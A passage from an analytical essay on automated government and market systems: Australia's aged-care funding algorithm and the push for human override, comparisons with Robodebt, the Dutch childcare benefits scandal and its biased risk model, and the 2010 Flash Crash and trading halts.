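The department later cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to the Aged Care Guide, officials' evidence at a Senate hearing revealed that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Both accounts can be true, because the department had tested the questions and collected many answers but had not tested what happened when the algorithm's result was final.

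### Complaints, reviews and a promised exception

An older person who disagrees with a funding level can ask the department in writing to reconsider it within 28 days. A review can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire, but it is less useful if the answers are right and the level is still too low, because a reviewer who applies the same rules to the same answers should reach the same result. The public also could not see all the calculations. In an internal email, an official noted that the published rules covered the first two layers of the algorithm but not the equations for compounding factors.

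The same official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a "black box". The Ombudsman later called it one. The official was right that the department could inspect every step, which is not possible with many machine learning systems, but this made little difference to an older person deciding whether to ask for a review.

Complaints reached politicians quickly. On 20 February, members of parliament from outside the main parties wrote to the aged care minister, Sam Rae, about their constituents' problems with the new assessments (*Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, 2026). In March, the minister insisted that complaints were minimal, according to headlines collected in Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*. By late April, hundreds of older people had reported that the tool had placed them in a lower category. The number of complaints was a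 poor guide to the number of errors, because many of the people affected were frail, and they had only 28 days to seek a review and could not easily tell whether a disappointing result was wrong.

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April, and the Australian Human Rights Commission supported it (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In July the government began letting assessors refer results to the department if they thought them wrong. This restored part of the missing feedback loop, since assessors could now report mistakes. But they still could not correct them, and a central team had to find time to consider each referral.

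In his report of 26 October, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" it had created. He doubted that the July route was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays the Guardian's account. He also found that the department had neither ensured that assessment organisations met their quality-control duties nor checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

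Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong, so his report shows that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but not how much harm the tool has done. He recommended an independent clinical evaluation and changing the law so that officials making decisions can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

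The department "noted" the proposal to change the law, which does not commit it to act. By then the government had made some concessions. It published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, though Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce results. On 16 October it announced a stronger review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report in the first half of 2027.

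In November, a Senate committee went further and called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The call came in an interim report with 19 recommendations. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, accused the government of rationing care. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, had already introduced a bill to restore override and require decision notices to explain how officials had used the tool. Rae defended the government's spending, which he said had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion, and blamed unspent money on providers' limited capacity. Limited capacity may explain why people wait for services they have been granted, but not why an assessor cannot correct the grant.

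### Testing the case for consistency

The department's main argument for limiting override is that people with similar needs should receive similar funding. Its notes describe the aim as "consistent and equitable outcomes". This is a serious argument, because money for aged care is limited and trained assessors can disagree about the same person. If assessors could change the result freely, an older person with a generous assessor or a persuasive family might receive more than a neighbour with the same needs.

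Another argument for restricting overrides is that assessors who quietly corrected bad results might hide the algorithm's faults and keep them from being fixed, as Post Office staff did with Horizon's duplicated cash deliveries. But this is only a danger if nobody studies the corrections. Assessors using the aged care tool already had to give a reason for each override, so the department could have counted the reasons and used them to find faults. Instead, it planned to monitor overrides as possible breaches of its guidance by assessors.

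Assessments that use the algorithm are also less consistent than they seem. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, but two assessors may enter different answers for the same older person. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool includes 11 clinical questionnaires, each with its own error rate. If each questionnaire were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right in only about 57 per cent of assessments. This overstates the problem, because assessors use only the questionnaires a case requires and many errors are too small to change the funding level. With three questionnaires, the figure is about 86 per cent. Still, the department relies on assessors for consistent answers, so it needs to know that they are qualified, and Anderson found that it had not checked them all.

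The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* criticises the department for attributing inappropriate results to assessors while forbidding them to correct those results. Assessors may well have entered some wrong answers. But if the department thinks their mistakes are common, it should be less confident that treating their answers identically produces fair funding.

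The department also has to weigh consistency against accuracy, which requires knowing how often the algorithm is wrong and how often assessors would correct or introduce errors. Suppose the algorithm assigns the wrong level to 100 of every 1,000 people, and assessors with the power to override it would correct half of these. Override then reduces the total number of errors only if assessors wrongly change fewer than 50 of the 900 correct results, or about one in 18. If the algorithm is wrong for only 20 people and assessors again correct half, they must wrongly change fewer than one in 98 correct results. The department can therefore justify a ban on override only if the algorithm is accurate enough.

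Nobody has published the real figures. The department could estimate them by asking assessors to record the level they would have chosen, and having clinicians review a random sample of cases without knowing which level came from the algorithm. The review would also reveal cases where funding is too high, which complaints miss because the people receiving it have no reason to complain.

Robodebt shows that consistency is not enough. Its income averaging treated people with the same annual total and benefit record alike, and it was consistently wrong for those with irregular income. An error in a single rule is easier to correct than many assessors' separate mistakes, because one repair fixes it for everyone. But somebody has to discover the error first, and an assessor sitting with the older person is well placed to do so. Consistency justifies making the aged care algorithm's result the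 default and requiring reasons for any departure, but it does not justify banning departures while the algorithm's error rate is unknown.

Rae has also defended the reform by pointing to the system it replaced. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) on 4 June, he said that some people had waited ten months for an assessment. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also records delays, with about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025 and an average wait of 53.5 days. A standard tool may make assessments faster, but an assessor still has to interview each person, so forbidding the assessor to change the result probably saves little time.

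### Whether correction came faster

Robodebt has made Australians quicker to recognise this kind of problem. Ruston and Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's advisory panel on aged care, both referred to it when criticising the aged care tool. The next table compares the two cases, with the time since each scheme began in brackets.

| Event | Robodebt | Integrated Assessment Tool |
|---|---|---|
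| Scheme begins | July 2015 | November 2025 |
| Ombudsman starts investigating | January 2017 (18 months) | April 2026 (5 months) |
| Ombudsman reports | April 2017 (21 months) | October 2026 (almost 12 months) |
| Government abandons the disputed rule | November 2019 (52 months) | Not by the Senate report of November 2026 (12 months) |

The improvement is smaller than it appears in the table. Robodebt attracted wide attention only after DHS put it online in September 2016. The Ombudsman started investigating about four months after that and reported after about seven, slightly faster than in aged care. The investigations differed more in what they found. In 2017 a senior official misled the Ombudsman, and the report did not address the central fault. In 2026 the Ombudsman directly identified the missing override power and recommended a law to restore it.

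The government also responded faster, offering a referral route within eight months. Politics may explain some of this, because home care users have families who vote and complain on their behalf, and few people suspect them of cheating. Robodebt's targets faced more suspicion. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency avoid language that adds to the stigma and shame of receiving support.

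The state learned less about how to build such systems. Anderson found that the health department had not complied with two of the Royal Commission's recommendations. One was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a way to seek review, and let the public see the algorithms and the rules behind them. The other was that a dedicated body should keep watch over automated decisions and audit them. The government is still planning its general framework for such decisions. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that, in another investigation, the Ombudsman found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments through a partly automated system. According to the subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, this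 happened because the law was changed but the system wasn't.

Robodebt had no basis in law, so a recipient with a good lawyer could force the government to concede. The aged care rules, by contrast, require officials to follow the algorithm, so a court that applies them may have to uphold a result that the assessor thinks is wrong. Correction depends mainly on ministers and Parliament, who can change the rules but have no deadline for doing so.

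Delay is also harder to remedy. The government could return the money it had taken under Robodebt, even if it could not undo the distress. If the review route opens on schedule in January 2027, the first people the tool assessed will have waited 14 months for it. Anyone who received too little help at home during that time cannot be given the missed help later.

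## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority made thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often a full year's worth because of one small mistake. Many of the parents had paid slightly too little or left out a signature, and the injustice lay in the size of the penalty, whereas Robodebt charged many people who had reported their income correctly. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes a mother whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

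Two committees of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found causes beyond the algorithm that many accounts blame for the whole scandal. The first committee blamed lawmakers, officials and judges in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), but risk profiles were outside its remit. The second, chaired by van Nispen, examined risk profiles and described a discriminatory risk model as one failure among many in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

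### The benefit and the all-or-nothing rule

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs. Families with the lowest incomes generally receive the most, so they have the most to repay if something goes wrong. The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance and settles the exact amount later. Until 2011 its computer system was so inadequate that staff checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. By then parents had usually spent the money on childcare.

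If the office found a defect, such as an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution, it reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. Suppose, using invented figures, that childcare costs €20,000 a year and the state covers 90 per cent, so a family receives €18,000. The family pays the childcare agency only €19,500. Under a proportional rule, it would be entitled to 90 per cent of that amount, or €17,550, and would repay €450. The office's all-or-nothing rule meant it would have to repay all €18,000.

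Parents could normally ask to repay what they could afford, and after two years the office stopped actively collecting the rest. It refused this arrangement to anyone it suspected of intent or gross negligence. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, or €750 a month on a debt of €18,000. If they fell behind, the office could seize their car or force them to sell their home. Officials labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as suspected of intent or gross negligence from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample of these labels and judged 94 per cent of them unjustified by the standards of 2020, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded a reason.

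### Harm from the law, the officials and the model

The law's main defect was its lack of a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules when the result was unreasonable. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused because it wanted the office to work like a machine and thought exceptions would disrupt its work. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add a clause but never put it to a vote.

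But the law did not require the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the benefits office asked the state's lawyer whether it could reclaim everything from parents who had paid no contribution. He advised judging each case individually and thought a proportional award was possible, though he called the strict reading arguable. Officials chose the strict reading because they believed they were dealing with fraud.

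Officials also chose to punish parents in groups. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud, including childcare agencies. When it suspected an agency, the benefits office could stop payments to all of the agency's customers before examining any of them individually. Senior officials assumed that 80 per cent of such parents were in the wrong. The 2020 committee found no figures to support this assumption. In the best-known case, CAF 11, the office pursued the parents even after investigators had concluded that the agency itself was not committing fraud.

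The risk model came last. The consultancy Deloitte helped the office build software that learned from past correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators such as income and family situation. The software gave each new application a score, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. It was meant to find errors, but the office also used the scores to look for fraud. According to the 2024 committee, nobody had tested whether the indicators predicted fraud.

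One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which is not a condition for receiving the benefit. The data protection authority found that the office had discriminated by using this indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It also found that the office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

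Older and simpler methods show some of the same prejudice. In July 2010 an official proposed a points system that added 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for a Nigerian or Dominican one, and subtracted 50 for savings or other assets. The committee presents this as an example from a memo, which does not show that anyone used those exact scores. The office did use a rule that flagged every claim above €20,000 a year. It borrowed the idea from value added tax, where a large claim may well need checking, but among parents the rule picked out those with the lowest incomes.

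The model greatly affected who was checked. In the office's figures, 82 per cent of applicants in the highest-ranked group had a household income below €20,000, compared with 7 per cent of other applicants. The government attributed part of the difference to poorer parents receiving larger benefits, but accepted that the model might also have been biased.

The model can explain only part of the harm. The first large repayment demands date from 2008 to 2010, and officials adopted the all-or-nothing rule in 2009, four years before the model existed. Without the model, the office would still have sent ruinous demands to the families it found in other ways. If officials had used the model with a proportional rule, they would still have checked some groups unfairly often, but a small underpayment would have cost a family hundreds of euros instead of thousands. The model itself added to the harm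 by steering scrutiny towards people with little money or a foreign background.

### How fear of fraud fed itself

In August 2009 an internal team looking into childcare benefit fraud found many individual cases but little sign of organised fraud. By the summer of 2010, officials were speaking of systematic fraud. On 21 April 2013, a television programme reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. The crackdown that followed also covered childcare benefits. The office finished the risk model and put it into use over the long weekend of the king's inauguration, 27 to 30 April. The finance ministry gave the office €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned the money back every year by paying out less in unjustified benefits.

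The loop has four positive links. Fear of fraud led to stricter rules and checks, which turned more mistakes into suspected fraud. This made fraud look more common, which added to the fear.

The link between strict rules and apparent fraud is well documented. Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* quotes Martijn van der Steen, a professor of public administration who had been involved in training the office's staff. By his account, the office treated parents who hadn't supplied correct information as fraudsters, even if they had only forgotten something. In 2013, a proposal from a joint project with the social affairs ministry used the term "fraudulent parents" for those whose paperwork had defects. It also noted that most parents and childminding agencies had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets, which meant that most of the agencies'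 customers were fraudsters under its definition.

The last link, from apparent fraud back to fear, is harder to measure. Ministers saw the cases as fraud because officials presented them that way. Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister from 2014 to 2017, received figures on the anti-fraud team's results but no account of how it treated parents. The 2024 committee also concluded that the expected savings gave officials a reason to look for more fraud even where there was none. But some of the fraud was real, and newspapers and members of parliament would probably have demanded action even without figures from the benefits office. Van der Steen pointed out that the public had wanted zero tolerance too.

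### Whether the model learned from its own selections

A learning model can add another feedback loop inside the software. If two groups of 1,000 families each include 100 that have made a mistake, and officials check half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on those counts would rate the first group five times as risky, so officials would check it even more. Using the share of checked files that contain a mistake, instead of the count, would avoid this, provided officials judged both groups equally strictly.

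The surviving documents show parts of such a loop. Before the learning model, the office had built a risk model in Excel that used inspection results from 2009 to 2011. Unpaid repayment demands were among the factors in a parent's score. The model was designed to let officials accept a doubtful claim from a low-scoring parent without asking for documents, but examine the same claim closely if it came from a high-scoring parent. Mistakes by low-scoring parents would then tend to stay hidden.

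The finance ministry gave the 2024 committee a note on how many people had been "fed back" into the learning model's training data after the model selected them and officials checked them by hand. This indicates that at least some findings from selected cases returned to the model. The number of judgements varied greatly from year to year, and Deloitte complained in 2016 that the office was not retraining the model regularly. The ministry could supply only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and none of the model's results, so the committee could not establish whether or how far the training cases had changed the scores. It did find that the office had repeatedly selected the same groups, which it said strengthened a feedback loop of confirmation bias.

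### Ten years without correction

Parents could object to a demand, but the office took far too long to answer, and its reviews were not independent enough of the first decision. Those who went to court usually lost. The Council of State held that judges did not have to ask whether a full repayment was proportionate. The office had sought these rulings to confirm its strict line, and it treated each one as permission to continue. It then demanded full repayment for defects in paperwork as well as for unpaid contributions, and the court accepted that too. The 2020 committee described the officials and the judges as reinforcing each other for years. Convictions and confidence in Horizon reinforced each other in a similar way.

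The rulings also discouraged ministers from being lenient. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, then the junior finance minister, wanted one group of parents to pay only their missing contribution. On 19 December the court upheld a full repayment in another case. His officials told him the law left no alternative, and he gave in. At the end of 2014 tax officials proposed the same softer approach to the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the policy, but its officials did not want the change. Wiebes had offered to raise it with the social affairs minister, Lodewijk Asscher, but forgot, and nobody reminded him. Asscher's ministry was working on a system to pay childcare providers directly, which the government abandoned in 2018.

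In March 2017 the benefits office's own legal specialist told its managers that they had acted wrongly in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told Wiebes about it. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 families in the same case. Ministers treated the case as an isolated one that officials had already dealt with. When parliament asked whether the parents had suffered unnecessary harm, Wiebes replied in September that there was no sign of it, an answer he later called idiotic.

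Parliament had approved the law and demanded toughness, so its members had helped to create the problem they were supposed to detect. They also received late, incomplete and sometimes false information. Parliament did not see the full 2017 legal advice until autumn 2020, after the committee had read passages aloud at a public hearing. Persistent questioning by members of parliament and by journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL finally got the government to act. In June 2019 their questions led Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor, to learn that officials had treated the CAF 11 parents as fraudsters without good grounds.

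Snel and the junior social affairs minister decided on 9 October 2019 to develop a proportional rule. On 23 October, the Council of State abandoned its support for the all-or-nothing approach. Parliament had not changed the relevant law, so the judges could have adopted the new reading earlier. The proportional rule took effect on 25 December, ten years after the state's lawyer had suggested something similar. The Council of State apologised to parents in 2021.

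### The flat payment

Compensation began with the CAF 11 parents, 280 of whom had received it by Christmas 2019. Otjes reports in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that when the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, it expected to compensate about 9,000 families. On the same day, the cabinet published a decree, attached to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), that created a flat payment of €30,000 so that the office could pay victims quickly. People with larger losses could receive more.

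The government at first expected several thousand victims, but the estimate had reached 26,000 parents by the time Erasmus Magazine interviewed van der Steen. In the end, 44,000 people received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

That article summarises an investigation the newspaper NRC published in June 2026, based on internal emails and memos and the accounts of seven unnamed people closely involved. The seven people told NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. At €30,000 each, this would come to at least €600 million.

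The dispute concerns one ground for compensation. The government had decided that the office was biased if it stopped a parent's benefit without first sending a "stop letter", because the parent then had no chance to respond. Many parents said they had received no letter. Officials warned from the start that the office's records showed otherwise in many cases. NRC's sources said successive junior ministers knew about the records but blocked their use, partly because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. Earlier in 2026 the government's audit service had confirmed that the records existed and found no reason to doubt their accuracy.

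The finance ministry replied that nobody could say how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file, but it did not explicitly deny the findings. It said there had been a "widely shared assumption" at the start that the letter records were incomplete, so the government had decided to believe parents who said they had received nothing.

The audit service's finding makes NRC's account more credible than the unnamed sources alone would, but it does not confirm the figure of 20,000. A letter in the records does not prove that the office treated the parent well. A parent who received one might still have had to repay a full year's benefit over a missing signature, and might have qualified for compensation on that ground.

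### Overshoot or a deliberate choice

There were good reasons for generous rules in January 2021. The 2020 committee had just found that the ministries kept poor records and gave parliament unreliable information. Parents had spent years trying to prove their honesty to the benefits office, and a strict test would have made them prove it again to the same office. Many also needed money urgently, and wrongly refusing a family in debt does more damage than wrongly paying another family €30,000.

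How much more damage using the letter records would have done depends on their accuracy. Suppose NRC's figure is right, so 24,000 of the 44,000 were real victims, and using the records would have excluded all of the other 20,000. If errors in the records had also led the office to refuse 20 per cent of the real victims, 4,800 families would have lost their payment. By not using the records, the government would then have spent €600 million to protect these families, or €125,000 per family. If the records had wrongly excluded only 1 per cent, or 240 families, the cost would have been €2.5 million per family. Even then, the government could have protected them more cheaply by letting parents challenge the records and giving them the benefit of the doubt.

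The compensation scheme began as a deliberate choice to accept some wrong payments in order to avoid wrongful refusals. If NRC's account is correct, it became closer to overshoot as the warnings accumulated, because ministers kept acting on an old assumption that the records were unreliable when they could have checked. Ministers would then be partly responsible for the delay. Their fear of looking soft on fraud had given way to a fear of looking harsh to parents, but in both periods they did not act on what their own officials knew.

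The office could have run a check without delaying any payments, by paying parents immediately and then comparing a random sample of 400 files with the letter records. If 45 per cent of those files had contained a letter that the parent denied receiving, the share across all files would probably have been within five percentage points of that. Ministers could then have changed the rule for later applicants or openly defended the extra cost to parliament. Correcting the payments now is much harder, because demanding €30,000 back from parents who relied on the government's decision could put some of them in debt to the tax authority again.

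## The 2010 Flash Crash and trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated traders drove many American share prices far below any sensible value, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. In the market where regulators think the crash began, the recovery started with an automatic five-second pause in trading. The exchange had built this balancing loop in advance, whereas the Dutch government took ten years to abandon its all-or-nothing rule.

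### A sale tied to trading volume

Share prices had been falling that day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2.32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company owned shares, and selling the futures would protect it if shares fell further.

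*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs what happened next. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

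The algorithm sold quickly because trading volume was high. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, traders had exchanged an average of about 2.4 million E-mini contracts a day over the previous three days, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace, an algorithm selling 9 per cent of the volume would need about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. For it to finish in 20 minutes at the same share, the market had to trade about 42,000 contracts a minute, seven times the average.

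The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very often but try to hold few contracts at once. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, more than a third of the total, many of them with one another. The algorithm counted all this trading as volume and sold faster, although the same contracts were changing hands repeatedly and few buyers were keeping them.

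By 2.45 and 28 seconds, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At 2.40, the S&P 500 was about 4.4 per cent below the previous day's close, and a few minutes later it was about 8.6 per cent below, according to a joint presentation by the SEC and CFTC (2010).

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the E-mini. The system does this if waiting "stop orders" would push the price down too far. A stop order here is an instruction to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a single reopening price. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3.08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the plunge.

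The algorithm kept selling throughout the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 in about the next seven minutes, faster than before the pause. Heavy selling therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, because the market could absorb it once buyers had returned.

The exchanges had no shared trading pause for individual shares, and many shares kept falling after 2.45 p.m. Stop orders from small investors reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 per cent above or below their 2.40 prices.

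### Two reinforcing loops and a pause

In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the economist Donald Marron used "positive feedback", another name for a reinforcing loop, to refer to the first loop in this table. The second loop explains why prices fell so far, and the third is the exchange's pause.

| Loop | Links | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Algorithm's sales → resale among high-frequency traders (+) → trading volume (+) → algorithm's sales (+) | Reinforcing |
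| Withdrawal | Price → willingness to buy (+) → price (+) | Reinforcing |
| Pause | Speed of the fall → pause (+) → waiting buy orders (+) → speed of the fall (−) | Balancing |

A short calculation shows how much the volume loop depends on resale. Let V(t) be the market's volume in minute t, and let B be the trading that would happen anyway. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells leads to m contracts of trading, including its own sale:

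V(t+1) = B + 0.09 m V(t)

If nobody resells the contract, m is 1 and volume settles only 10 per cent above B. It settles at 1.8 times B if m is 5, and at ten times B if m is 10. If m is above about 11, volume grows every minute until the algorithm has nothing left to sell. For this loop alone to raise volume sevenfold, m would have to be about 9.5. Many people had their own reasons to trade that afternoon, so the loop probably explains only part of the rise.

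A lower price usually attracts buyers, so the loop between price and buying is a balancing one. In the withdrawal loop, a falling price drives buyers away instead. A buyer who sees a price drop very quickly may suspect that others know something, and many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved abnormally. A trading halt gives buyers time to find out that there is no news.

### The dispute over causes

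Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day while holding small positions as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders.

Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other intermediaries never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. Most of the difference went to traders who bought futures while selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market.

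The researchers also compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in price. High-frequency traders tended to buy as prices rose and sell as they fell, while the slower intermediaries did the opposite. During the crash this relationship changed for the slower intermediaries but stayed the same for the high-frequency traders, so a regulator who had inspected any of their programs on an ordinary day would have found nothing broken.

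As they revised their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues changed their account of how far high-frequency traders were to blame for the crash. In a 2011 version, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In 2014, they wrote that the traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the final version, they emphasise that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. The three accounts are compatible, because behaviour that is harmless on a normal day can add to a fall when buyers are scarce. The regulators' report relied partly on the paper's first version, so its agreement with the paper isn't independent confirmation.

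Others doubted the role of the large sale. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company had only offered contracts at stated prices and waited for someone to accept, and had never placed orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that about half of its orders were of this kind and half were orders to sell at whatever price was available. Menkveld and Yueshen also suggested that the usual trading between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down, which would have kept buyers out. Another group found unusual signs of one-sided trading in the hours before the crash.

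In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, which is called spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen the spoofing in their data, which left out orders that never led to a trade. It is uncertain how much his orders contributed to the crash. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), and the later evidence fits that view better than any single-cause account.

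### Cancelled trades and new limits

That evening the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from their 2.40 p.m. level. This spared many small investors an absurd loss, but the cut-off was arbitrary. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, while someone who had sold it for $17 did not. Cancellation may also weaken the next recovery, because people who buy during a panic help to stop the fall, and they have less reason to take that risk if the exchange may undo their best purchases.

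Preventing such trades is better than reversing them. After the regulators' preliminary findings, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading. The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops all share trading after a large fall, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index dropped 10 per cent. At its lowest point, the Dow was down about 9.2 per cent, according to SEC and CFTC figures.

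The regulators lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 per cent from the previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The regulators also introduced price bands for single shares, known as "limit up–limit down", which prevent trades too far above or below a share's average price over the last five minutes. For the largest companies the limit is 5 per cent during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

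### When halts blocked the recovery

*US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the fund manager BlackRock, describes 24 August 2015 as the first serious test of these rules. Prices had fallen sharply around the world, and sell orders built up before the American market opened. The market worked for most of the day, but many prices moved wildly in the first hour.

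WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) reports that the price bands triggered more than 1,200 five-minute pauses that morning. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the pauses, about 85 per cent, were in exchange-traded funds. Such a fund owns a basket of shares, and investors trade it like a single share. Trading firms normally keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is also a balancing loop, and it works only when both markets are open. If the fund or many of its shares are paused, the firms cannot make both trades safely, so they hold back. Some funds traded that morning far below the value of their shares.

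Pauses also occurred while prices were recovering. Suppose a fund worth $100 opens at $70 in a panic, and its 10 per cent band pauses trading each time the price rises by that much. Trading pauses at $77, $84.70 and about $93 before the price reaches $100. The three pauses add 15 minutes to the recovery, and anyone who sells in the meantime gets less than the fund is worth.

BlackRock and WisdomTree sell exchange-traded funds, so they had a reason to blame the trading rules instead of their products. According to *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015), the SEC staff's 88-page study, *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, made no policy recommendations. The bands did prevent one kind of harm seen in 2010, because a share already trading at $40 could no longer drop to a few cents in a single trade. Their weakness was that they treated moves towards the right price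 the same as moves away from it.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, a 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5 per cent and trading stopped. After trading resumed, the index took only seven minutes to extend its loss to 7 per cent, and trading volume surged (Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016)). On 7 January, the first halt came at 9.42 am, 12 minutes after the market opened (Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016)). The market closed for the day after 14 minutes of trading in total (the World Economic Forum's *What just happened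 to China’s stock markets?* (2016)), so the fall from 5 to 7 per cent took about two minutes.

The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening, saying it had amplified volatility instead of having the expected effect. By then, share prices in Shanghai had fallen 12 per cent since the end of December.

### The magnet effect

A trading halt can cause the selling it is meant to prevent. Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell while they can, which brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold that triggers the halt seems to attract the price.

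Suppose an investor expects to lose 3 per cent if the market closes before she can sell, while selling immediately in a falling market costs her an extra 1 per cent. Selling at once is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of closure is more than one in three. Her sale lowers the price a little, which raises the chance of closure and persuades more cautious investors to sell as well. This reinforcing loop is stronger when people lose more by being unable to trade. Most investors lose almost nothing by waiting five seconds, so the pause in Chicago gave them little reason to rush. An investor who is locked in until the next day can lose a lot, especially if she has borrowed to buy shares.

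The distance between thresholds matters too. In China, the first halt gave investors 15 minutes to consider that a further fall of only two percentage points would fully close the market. In the United States, the second halt comes six points after the first, and closure comes seven points after that.

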